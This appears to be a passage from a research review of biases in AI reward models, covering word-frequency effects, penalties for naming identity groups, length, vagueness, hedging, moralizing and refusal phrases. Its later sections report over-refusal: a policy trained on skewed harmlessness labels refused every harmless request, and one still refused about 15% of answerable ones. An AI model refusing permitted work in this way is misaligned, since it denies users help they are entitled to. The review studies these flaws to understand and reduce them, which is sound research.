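The comparison may make the reward models look worse than they are. Someone who asks for the worst thing ever needs a grader that can tell "genocide" from "traffic", but not one that can tell "joy" from "bliss", since both are wrong answers. For that question, a competent grader would also distinguish more sharply between bad things than between good ones. A reward model with a different slope for each question isn't necessarily inconsistent, unlike the people in the holiday example.

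The more practical concern is that developers nearly always ask annotators to choose the better of two replies, not the worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this could leave reward models good at ranking pleasant replies and poor at ranking harmful ones, whereas a developer who wants to prevent harm needs the opposite. They did not test this. To do so, researchers could have annotators pick the worse reply, train a second reward model on those choices and compare it with the first.

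### Longer replies

Christian and colleagues also tested replies longer than a single word, using an optimiser that swaps tokens to raise or lower a reply's score. They ran it on the small Gemma-based model. The optimiser doesn't try every combination, so it may have missed replies with even higher or lower scores.

The highest-scoring replies were often ungrammatical and full of emoji. Formatting made a large difference. "LOVE" scored 4.56 by itself and 9.05 with the asterisks that produce bold type. The lowest-scoring replies, at around −16, were strings of programming tokens, regardless of the question.

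Replies that called the question subjective scored well for both "best" and "worst", especially "worst". This is partly due to where the search began. The high-scoring "subjective" reply about the best thing ever came from a search that started with a sentence saying there is no objectively best thing, while a search that started from a row of x's produced a garbled tribute to "authentic Love". For the worst thing ever, however, a search that started from x's did reach a reply containing "Never measurable, debated". The evidence that this model favours noncommittal replies of more than one word is therefore stronger for the negative question. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model may be avoiding negative content even where the question calls for it.

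### Does the framing effect show up in trained models?

Several experiments have found that trained language models give different advice when a question is framed differently. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, a 2026 paper, tested seven models on high-stakes decisions, describing the same odds either as chances of gain or as chances of loss. The share of recommendations that changed category ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%. Recommendations varied much more between the two framings than across repeated runs of the same one.

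Even an ordinary paraphrase can flip a model's decision, so a framing effect has to flip decisions more often than paraphrasing does. *Framing Matters* (2026) measured both in six model families. Describing a scenario in language coloured by particular values flipped decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Describing it more vividly flipped them no more often than paraphrasing.

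*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses negation to avoid the problem of wordings that aren't quite equivalent. A model that agrees someone should do something ought to disagree that the person should not do it, so the researcher knows in advance which answers are consistent. Negation would suit reward models better than "best" and "worst" do. A reward model could score "yes" and "no" as replies to "Should I tell my father he is forgiven?" and then to "Should I avoid telling my father he is forgiven?" If "yes" scored higher both times, the pair of answers would be hard to defend as a moral view.

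These three papers tested policies, and their results don't say whether the sensitivity came from a reward model, from pretraining or from somewhere else.

### Common words score higher

Christian and colleagues also checked whether reward models favour words simply because they are common. In most models, words that appear more often in a large collection of British English got significantly higher scores. But positive words are more common than negative ones in English, so a preference for pleasant answers could produce the same result. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant frequency effect before and after they controlled for emotional tone.

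| Question | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

For "best", most of the apparent frequency effect disappears. More of it remains for "greatest", which is puzzling because the two questions are almost the same. The main evidence for a real frequency bias comes from "worst", where a preference for pleasant words can't explain the effect because pleasant words are the wrong answers.

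Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things they have seen often. They suspect that the base model's knowledge of which words are common influences the reward model's scores. Language models seem to treat frequency as a stand-in for other qualities elsewhere too. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models whose training text is public and found that their judgements of something's popularity matched how often it appeared in that text more closely than they matched its popularity on Wikipedia.

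The preference data could also be responsible. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work showing that human preference data favour familiar text. Fein and colleagues tested for a similar effect in reward models by asking whether a reply scores higher when its style is typical of a particular language model. This effect accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, but 4% to 16% for some language models. Those models belong to families whose output is common in preference datasets, which suggests that the data contribute, possibly alongside the base model.

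If the leak is real, reinforcement learning would amplify it. Christian and colleagues (2026) give the formula for the policy that results from training with a KL penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x, y)\big)$$

Here π is the probability of reply y to prompt x, r is the reward, and a larger β means more optimisation. Suppose the reward includes a small bonus for familiar replies, equal to c times the logarithm of the base model's own probability. Then the formula becomes

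$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \beta c} \, \exp\big(\beta\, r_{\text{rest}}(x, y)\big)$$

where r_rest is the reward without the bonus. The KL penalty already keeps the policy close to the base model's habits, and the bonus counts those habits a second time. Take two equally good answers, one of which the base model gives four times as often as the other. If βc were 0.5, the trained policy would give it eight times as often, since 4 to the power of 1.5 is 8. The 0.5 is invented, and frequency in British English is only a rough proxy for a base model's probabilities. Christian and colleagues (2025) do suggest that this bias may help explain why chatbots sound so generic, but they leave its interaction with the KL penalty to future work.

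### Comparison with human rankings

To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues (2025) used rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers compare two Wikipedia items at a time, shown with pictures. The site ranks the items with the Elo system from chess. The data covered about 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,300 items. Each reward model scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

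The ranking by the site's human visitors has an average correlation of 0.29 with a reward model's ranking, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. These are values of Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, the chance that two rankings put a random pair of items in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. So a reward model and the human ranking agree on about 65% of pairs, and two reward models agree on about 78%, while guessing would give 50%. The reward models still differ in their first choices. Five chose "Unconditional love", one chose "Sports bra", and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics.

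Agreement was closer for the 100 items that people ranked highest (τ = 0.19) than for the 100 they ranked lowest (τ = 0.08). People ranked the Holocaust last, and most of the models ranked it considerably higher. These results are only suggestive evidence that reward models distinguish less well among bad things than among good ones. Both figures are low partly because the items within each group are close together, and with only 100 items, chance typically moves τ by about 0.07.

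Some of the largest disagreements concern particular items:

| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

A rank of 320 is still in the top 5%, so the models scored the universe highly. The two entries about sex are more revealing because they mean almost the same thing and people ranked them close together, but the models put them nearly 4,000 places apart. The reward models' scores for those two entries depend heavily on the words and little on what the words refer to.

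### Names of identity groups

The human ranking put "Black people" in roughly the top 3% of items, but the average reward model put it in the bottom eighth. The token searches gave similar results. When Christian and colleagues added up the scores for "best" and "worst", the lowest-scoring token was "Jews" for the small Gemma-based model and "homosexual" for the Llama-based model from the same developer. "Jews" also appeared in the lowest-scoring two- and three-token replies for both "greatest" and "worst".

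Christian and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of harmlessness training. Preference datasets contain many hateful replies, which annotators reject, and hateful replies often name a group. If the same names rarely appear in good replies, the reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the name itself. Older hate-speech detectors had this problem, flagging harmless sentences because they contained words like "Muslim" or "mosque". Christian and colleagues call the result "linguistic erasure", because a policy trained on such scores might learn to avoid mentioning these groups even where it should mention them.

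The explanation is plausible, and the low scores under both questions support it. A model biased against Jews would presumably give "Jews" a high score as the worst thing ever, but this one gave it a very low score. The small Gemma-based model's lowest combined scores also include "Whites" and "Germans" alongside "Blacks", "Asians" and "Arabs", so that model seems to penalize naming any ethnic or national group. But nobody has checked the explanation against the training data, which developers document poorly.

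There are several reasons to be careful with the comparison to people. The site's volunteers were unrepresentative and had no incentive to answer truthfully. The number of comparisons per item ranged from 6 to 3,195. The pictures also gave the volunteers context that the reward models lacked, and a group name without context can appear in a history lesson or in a slur.

The difference between the tasks also matters especially for this item. A visitor choosing between Black people and sliced bread has an easy decision, and choosing the bread would be offensive. The reward model has no such comparison to make. It grades "Black people" as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and most people would find it strange to answer that question with the name of any race. Some of the gap between 203 and 6,591 may therefore come from the change of question. Comparing "Black people" with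 "White people" on the same prompt would remove most of this problem, as would scoring full replies that are identical except for the group they mention.

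## Length, vagueness and hedging

The noncommittal reply to the daughter is longer than the plain "no", contains few specifics, and never commits to an answer. A reward model might favour or penalize any of these traits. Researchers have measured all three, but mostly on questions unrelated to ethics. The main studies in this section scored replies with reward models or analysed human choices, and none trained a policy.

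### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their counterfactual pairs with the double-rewriting method from *RATE*, using GPT-4o to exaggerate one feature of an answer and then remove it. For length, they first instructed GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

They calculated two numbers for each feature. The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the exaggerated reply:

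$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0]$$

Here N is the number of pairs, Δs is the exaggerated reply's score minus the other reply's score, and the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of three human judges choose differently:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

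where h is 1 if the majority preferred the exaggerated reply and 0 if it didn't.

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on individual pairs. Suppose it picks the longer reply in only the first two of four pairs, and people pick the longer reply in only the last two. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree about every pair. A milder version of this happened with replies that flatter the user. The reward models chose them about as often as people did, but contradicted the majority in roughly 40% of pairs.

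The study covered four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Across the five features, their preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons; choosing at random would give 50%.

That figure treats the human majority as the right answer, and for length the majority was often narrow. The published agreement rates count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so they imply that all three judges agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs but only 16% of the length pairs. Judges choosing at random between two options would all agree 25% of the time, although these judges could also vote for a tie. Another three judges could easily have reversed many of the length verdicts, so some of the miscalibration on length probably reflects disagreement among people.

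### Longer replies

On ordinary questions from a chatbot comparison website, the four reward models preferred the longer reply in 60.1% of pairs, and people preferred it in 33.7%. Earlier work had found that longer replies tend to win in preference datasets. The rewriting makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't fully separate length from content. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds that aerobic exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, which is information a reader might reasonably want.

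Fein and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using school mathematics, where a solution can be right or wrong whatever its length. For each problem, they collected a wrong solution of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171 words, and had a language model expand the correct one to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is original or expanded.

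| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, an older model from 2023, could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length. Padding the correct solution raised its accuracy to 83.7%, but only because it favored the longer solution. It would presumably have done very badly if the wrong solution had been padded instead. Padding a correct solution made the four newer models more likely to choose a short wrong one, and brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy close to chance. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long replies, and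 Fein and colleagues interpret the result as an overcorrection.

The newer reward models don't appear to penalize length in general. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the same four models still tended to give longer replies higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations pool replies to different prompts, and the longer replies may also be better. The penalty might apply only to solutions padded to nearly three times their natural length, and some of it would be justified if the language model made mistakes while padding them.

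Neither experiment shows which reply to the daughter's question a current reward model would favor. The extra paragraphs in the long reply raise considerations like honesty and comfort, so they aren't padding in the way that extra text in a math answer can be. Fein and colleagues note that the effect of length is harder to measure on open-ended questions, which have no correct answer to hold fixed.

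### Vague replies

A vague reply makes many general claims and develops none of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on 100 questions about language-technology research, because scientific questions call for detail and a preference for vagueness would clearly be a flaw. They wrote rewriting instructions for a broad overview that sounds comprehensive, and then for a specific version of about the same length.

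The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, much more often than people chose it, and their choice differed from the human majority's more than half the time. One of the questions was about how researchers had studied "clarification question generation", which means getting a chatbot to ask what the user meant. The specific answer discussed particular kinds of language model. The reward models scored it below the vague answer, which mentioned objectives, data, applications and future challenges in a phrase or two each.

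The apparent preference for vagueness could partly be a preference for structure, because the vague answer in this example is laid out under labelled headings and the same reward models strongly favour list-like formatting. The human judgements also call for caution. The questions required expertise, so the judges were members of the research team, and they knew what the study was about.

Vagueness is harder to identify in moral advice than in technical answers. "Every family is different, and honesty and compassion both matter" is clearly vague. But a reply that lists four considerations without developing any of them might help the daughter more than a detailed analysis of one. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose technical questions to avoid disputes about what counts as vague.

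### What the training data explain

To find out where these preferences come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two replies used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Reward models can learn to favor things people don't want, such as jargon. When judges compared two versions of the same answer, rewritten to differ in jargon but not in expertise, they preferred the one with jargon only 20.9% of the time. The reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time, which is closer to the pattern in the training data. One plausible reason is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary replies, so annotators who reward expertise also end up rewarding jargon.

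The explanation is weaker for length and vagueness, because Bharadwaj and colleagues report no comparable imbalance in favour of either feature. They suggest that annotators may let vague statements pass because such statements are hard to prove wrong, but they didn't test this. Across all five features, the average correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices was +0.36, while the correlation with human choices on the same pairs was −0.12. The reward models tended to choose responses with features that people, on average, mildly disliked, and the training data explain only part of this tendency.

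Results from another dataset, HH-RLHF, give little support to the idea that annotators simply reward length. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on this public Anthropic dataset, which Revel and colleagues studied. They found that features such as length and refusal had weak effects by themselves but mattered in combination.

### Hedging on factual questions

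The evidence on stated uncertainty is clearer than the evidence on length. Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from four datasets and wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Hedging the correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

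The table averages their per-model results for each dataset. The middle column shows how often a wrong answer scored higher when it expressed doubt than when it didn't, which should happen most of the time. The last column shows how often a correct answer that expressed doubt outscored a confident wrong one, which should happen nearly always if the model knows the answer.

| Dataset | Doubtful wrong answer beats confident wrong answer | Doubtful right answer beats confident wrong answer |
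|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC (school mathematics) | 8% | 33% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 15% | 47% |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 17% | 40% |
| PlausibleQA (general knowledge with plausible wrong answers) | 26% | 54% |

Even Skywork-Llama-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, scored a confident wrong answer higher than a right answer that expressed doubt in most cases on three of the four datasets. On mathematics, it gave the higher score to the confident version of a wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

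The penalty for doubt hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the confident version of the correct answer in 99.8% of the questions it got right and 98.7% of those it got wrong. A good grader might penalize doubt about an answer it recognizes as right, since the doubt is unnecessary, but it should prefer the less certain version of an answer it judges wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B followed this pattern on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the confident version in 85% of the questions it got right and only 24% of those it got wrong.

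In a related test, Fein and colleagues labelled the answers "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" and checked whether the label each reward model favoured correlated with the model's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models and about zero for DeBERTa.

The size of the penalty probably depends on the wording. The main test used a single expression of doubt, which also added a preamble to a very short answer, so some of the penalty may be for the preamble rather than the doubt. Comparing that expression with an equally long but confident opening, such as "I have checked this carefully, and the answer is", would separate the two effects.

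The penalty also varies with the subject. It was largest in mathematics and smallest on PlausibleQA, where the wrong answers were selected for being believable. This is compatible with reward models penalizing doubt less where doubt is more reasonable. If that trend continued, they might penalize it least on contested moral questions, but the four datasets can't establish this because they cover only factual and reasoning tasks.

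These results seem to conflict with the one-word searches, in which noncommittal words such as "subjective" and "depends" scored well on questions of value. Annotators' choices can help show whether people want different things from answers to the two kinds of question.

### Neutrality and hedging in human choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. Their method converts each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model then reads examples in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it.

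They estimated each feature's effect on human choices with a regression:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here z is the strength of the feature in the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β is the effect of interest. Hedged replies are often longer, so without ℓ a preference for length could look like a preference for hedging. The researchers also tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the results are more relevant to value-laden prompts than those of the two studies above.

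The table gives the change in how often a reply wins when it has the feature, at equal length.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8 |
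| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Addresses a question about abortion with substantive information | +11 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on individual preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

PRISM is the most relevant dataset here because its organisers encouraged annotators to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Those annotators preferred balance to strong opinions, but they also disliked it when the chatbot declined to take any stance. Movva and colleagues conclude that they wanted the model to engage, with the right amount of balance. They would probably like a reply that sets out two views on abortion, with the facts behind each, and dislike one that says only "That is a deeply personal question."

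The other datasets don't show a general preference for neutrality. In Community Alignment, annotators were also asked to start conversations about values, yet making the answer depend on circumstances had almost no effect on their preferences. On Reddit, where users vote on each other's comments, definitive answers did better. The daughter's question is closer to a request for personal advice than to a debate about abortion, and people may want a different kind of answer from a chatbot when a parent is dying than when they ask about politics.

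The two datasets about values also differ in how well they can reveal a dislike of evasion. PRISM's replies come from 21 language models, and some engage with a topic while others decline. Community Alignment's replies come from a single model instructed to produce answers reflecting diverse values, so they differ more in content than in willingness to answer. Annotators can't show that they dislike evasion if every reply in a dataset engages with the question.

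The HH-RLHF result also needs careful reading because its feature combines uncertainty with deflection. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different text-embedding model, the matching feature was described as expressing confusion or lack of knowledge instead of giving a substantive answer. Annotators who reject such replies may not object to "I'm not sure, but I think you should tell him the truth". Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on this data could miss this distinction and learn to avoid uncertainty altogether.

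These are all correlations with human choices, and they don't measure what a reward model learns from the data. The features also predict choices less well than a trained reward model does, achieving 77% of its improvement over chance on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF.

### Explaining the contrast between facts and values

One explanation is that annotators want commitment on facts and neutrality on values, and that reward models have learned this. PRISM partly supports it, as does the make-up of two datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in a sample filtered for conversations containing claims, HH-RLHF consists mainly of factual questions, while Community Alignment has more moral and interpersonal ones. The penalty for uncertainty is large in HH-RLHF and absent in Community Alignment. However, the explanation also predicts that annotators should favour conditional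 answers to moral questions, and the absence of a penalty does not show that they do.

Annotators who choose a balanced reply may not actually prefer balance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that annotators who are unsure but have to choose may give an answer that reflects no real preference. On a hard moral question, an annotator with no settled view might pick the reply that takes no side because it is the easiest to defend. A reward model would learn the same thing from that choice as from one based on a considered belief that chatbots should stay neutral.

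The second explanation is that the studies measured different behaviours. Saying "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" admits a lack of knowledge, whereas calling a question subjective is a confident claim that it has no single answer. A reward model that favours confidence could therefore penalize the first and reward the second without treating facts and values differently. Vague replies also fit this explanation, because they can sound authoritative while committing to very little. Reward models favoured vagueness on technical questions, even though those questions have informative answers. I find this explanation more convincing than the first, though the vagueness and uncertainty experiments used different reward models.

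One finding fits it less well. He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B favoured replies that acknowledge uncertainty before committing to an answer. This might be peculiar to that model, or reward models might penalise doubt less in a full paragraph than in a one-line quiz answer.

The third possibility is that the two sets of results aren't comparable, and the contrast is smaller than it looks. The one-word searches ranked "depends" against every token in the vocabulary, including fragments of code, and many of those tokens made no sense as answers. The factual tests compared a hedged answer with one sensible alternative. The lists in which noncommittal words came first also ranked tokens by their combined score for "best" and "worst". "Love" ranks low on such a list because it is a terrible answer to the "worst" question, while "subjective" is passable for both. A high combined score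 therefore doesn't show that a reward model would prefer "subjective" to a good direct answer to either question.

### A matched test on moral questions

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using the same reward models to score the same kinds of hedge on factual questions, moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, and moral questions on which people are divided. Without the moral questions on which people agree, they couldn't tell whether a reward model was responding to moral language or to disagreement.

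Each question would need a plain answer, the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but", an answer that depends on a named circumstance, and a vague one, all of similar length. For the daughter, the third might be "Tell him the truth if he has always wanted honesty from you, and otherwise comfort him," which is conditional but still gives her something to act on. The vague answer might be only a remark about how personal the decision is, which doesn't help her decide.

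A test for hedging bias on contested questions also needs a plain answer on each side. Suppose a reward model gives 3 to "tell him the truth", 1 to "tell him he is forgiven" and 2 to "it depends". These scores favour honesty, with the hedge in between. A researcher who compared the hedge only with the second answer would wrongly conclude that the model favours hedging, and one who compared it only with the first would wrongly conclude that it penalises hedging. The scores should count as a preference for hedging only if the hedged reply outscores both plain answers.

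If the first explanation is right, "I'm not entirely sure, but" should lower scores on factual questions and raise them on contested moral ones. If the kind of hedge matters instead, the phrase should lower scores on both, while "it depends" should score well on the contested questions. If "it depends" scores lower than a plain answer when both are full sentences, the one-word format probably caused the high scores of noncommittal words.

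To call the result a bias, researchers would need human judges to rate the same replies. Three votes per pair would be too few, because the judges in the length experiment split so often. With a few dozen judges per question, researchers could compare the reward model with the distribution of human opinion and see whether the model favours the hedged reply more strongly than people do.

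## Moralizing tone, apology and refusal

A chatbot can avoid a question by hedging or refusing, and it can also scold the person who asked. People who call chatbots preachy often mean several behaviours at once, and a reward model could favour one of them while penalizing another. A man who asks, "How can I find out where my ex-wife lives now?" may need to send her a tax form, or she may have moved to get away from him.

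| What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|
| Declines the request | "I can't help you find her address." |
| Apologizes | "Sorry, all I can suggest is asking her lawyer." |
| Warns of a real risk | "If there's a restraining order, looking for her could get you arrested." |
| Judges the user | "A decent man would leave her alone." |

These can occur in any combination. The apology above comes with some help, and the warning could come before a full set of instructions.

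Researchers define moralizing differently. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, count a reply as judgmental if even one sentence criticizes the user's request or values. *Refusal Steering* (2025) counts a reply as moral lecturing only if most of it explains why the question is a problem. A reply that opens with "A decent man would leave her alone" and then gives three paragraphs on public records would be judgmental under the first definition but not a lecture under the second.

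Moralizing is harder to measure on moral questions, because a moral judgment may be what the user asked for. The daughter of the dying father asked what she should do, so "Lying to him would be wrong" answers her question. "You should be ashamed of considering it" is moralizing. A study that counted words like "wrong" and "unethical" would not reliably distinguish the two kinds of reply.

### Refusal phrases in RewardBench 2

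Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for surface patterns that reveal the preferred reply in RewardBench 2. A language model proposed patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for the word "sorry". The researchers kept the patterns associated with preferred or rejected replies in two separate parts of the data. They measured the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a reply with the pattern is preferred, divided by the same odds for a reply without it. A value of 1 means no association.

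The table shows four of the patterns that marked preferred replies in the safety subset. The last column gives the counts that best fit the published figures, assuming the second part of the data held 30% of the 450 safety prompts, which would give about 135 preferred and 405 rejected replies.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Share preferred | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | 161 | 100% | 22 of 22 |
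| Apology word such as "sorry" | 25.5 | 89% | 8 of 9 |
| Reply opens with an apology or refusal phrase | 15.6 | 78% | 46 of 59 |
| "Cannot", "can't" or "unable" | 10.2 | 67% | 62 of 93 |

*UNMASK* reports an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general in its main text, but its detailed results give that figure for refusals of requests about personal information. The exact size means little, because the odds ratio is infinite when a pattern never appears in a rejected reply, and adding a half to each count, a common correction, gives 161.

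Refusal phrases mark the preferred reply almost perfectly in one kind of item and fairly well in the rest. Apology words are also a strong sign of the preferred reply, but if the reconstruction is right, only about 6% of preferred replies contain any.

These patterns are in the test data, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not check whether any reward model relies on them. In a separate experiment on film reviews, they found words that predicted whether a review was positive, with odds ratios averaging about 5. But when they removed 13 of these patterns in turn without changing the meaning, the classifier's verdict barely changed. A refusal phrase in the safety subset may also predict the correct response without a reward model relying on it, because declining is correct for those requests and chatbots normally decline by saying "I can't help with that".

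The finding still matters to a developer who picks a reward model by its safety score. Refusal phrases are much more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones, so a reward model could gain accuracy by adding points for them, although it would sometimes favour a rejected reply that contains one. The developer can't tell from the score alone how much of a model's accuracy comes from such a bonus and how much from recognizing dangerous requests. The original *RewardBench* (2024) is more informative because it reports separate scores for requests a chatbot should refuse and harmless ones it should answer.

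The selection pressure applies much more to refusing than to apologizing, since a bonus for "sorry" could decide only a few items. There is no evidence that it applies to moralizing. None of the ten safety patterns listed by Ravuru and Srivastava involves judging the user, although a simple text rule would probably miss most judgmental sentences.

### OpenAI's separate score for judgmental language

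The most direct attempt to penalize judgmental language is the 2024 work by Mu and colleagues at OpenAI. They were concerned that annotators given vague instructions would fall back on their own biases, making the chatbot overcautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

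Their method adds a second score to the reward model's own:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each φ is a language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the reply is true, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental". The weights w determine how much each statement counts. To set them, the researchers generated four replies to each prompt. For a request the chatbot should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as judgment or irrelevance, and a reply with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until the total score ranked the replies in that order.

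Before adding the second score, they checked how a reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the same replies. Its scores did not separate ideal refusals, flawed refusals and forbidden content. This is one of the few published measurements of how a reward model scores judgmental refusals, but it is weak evidence about judgmental tone because the flawed group mixes judgment with other faults and the reward model's training data contained no unsafe requests.

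Mu and colleagues also trained policies and measured how often each one answered a forbidden request with an ideal refusal. An ideal refusal contains a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, and has no flaws. For their medium-sized policies, the share of ideal refusals was 0% with the helpfulness reward model alone, 76.7% with the rules added, and 93.8% with a reward model trained on human safety labels.

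The last figure is surprising, because the researchers designed the rules partly to avoid the problems of human labels. It probably reflects good instructions, which these annotators had worked with for months. In the simplified version that Mu and colleagues describe, a refusal with a short apology earns 7 out of 7 and loses a point for each flaw, including judgmental language. Human preference data can therefore teach a policy not to scold, as long as someone tells the annotators to mark scolding down. The same guideline makes an apology part of the ideal refusal, which may explain why apologies are associated with preferred replies in safety data.

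The measure combines several faults, so it doesn't show how often any of the policies judged the user.

### How harmlessness labels can reward refusal itself

The human labels had a different problem. After the first round of training on them, the policy refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the preference data, in which only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low. As a result, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Although the safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, the reward model scored needless refusals almost the same as helpful answers.

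A simplified case shows how the imbalance could do this. Imagine a reward model that can detect only whether a reply refuses. If the refusing reply wins three quarters of the pairs in which just one reply refuses, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(w) = 0.75, \quad\text{so}\quad w = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

The model adds 1.1 points to every refusal, whatever the request. A real reward model also takes the request as input, so it can learn that refusing is good only when the request is dangerous. But to learn this it needs examples in which the refusal loses the comparison, and the first dataset had too few.

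To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker replies to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained policy no longer refused everything, but human evaluators found that it still refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered, compared with 3% for the policy trained with rules. The refusals can therefore be traced from a skew in the labels, through the reward model's scores, to the policy's behaviour.

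A bias toward moral language could arise in the same way. Annotators who judge harmlessness see many requests for help with something cruel or illegal. If the harmless replies to these requests often include "that would be wrong" and the harmful ones rarely do, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding the phrase. Few examples would teach it that the phrase is unwelcome in reply to a harmless question, because annotators seldom see moralizing replies to such questions. Christian and colleagues gave a similar explanation for low scores on the names of identity groups, though here the bias would raise scores instead of lowering them.

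The idea that reward models favor moral language remains a hypothesis. The closest evidence is the preference for pointing out risks that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B. Their description of this preference covers both useful warnings and moral criticism, so the model may be favoring only the warnings.

Reducing excessive refusal would not necessarily reduce moralizing. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward for a reply to a harmless prompt is the average of a Skywork reward model's score and a verdict from GPT-5-mini, which checks only whether the reply refuses. A reply that scolded the user and then answered the question would pass that check, so whether the trained model learned to scold would depend on the Skywork score.

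### Do people vote against refusals and lectures?

The opposing view is that people dislike refusals and lectures, so preference data should teach reward models to penalize both. There is good evidence for one part of this, that people dislike refusals. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots on their own questions, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews earlier user studies and concludes that people generally prefer refusals that include explanations and alternatives over bare refusals.

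In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinations (fluent but false answers) than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. These refusals appear to have been based on what the system was able to answer, so the results may not apply to refusals on moral grounds.

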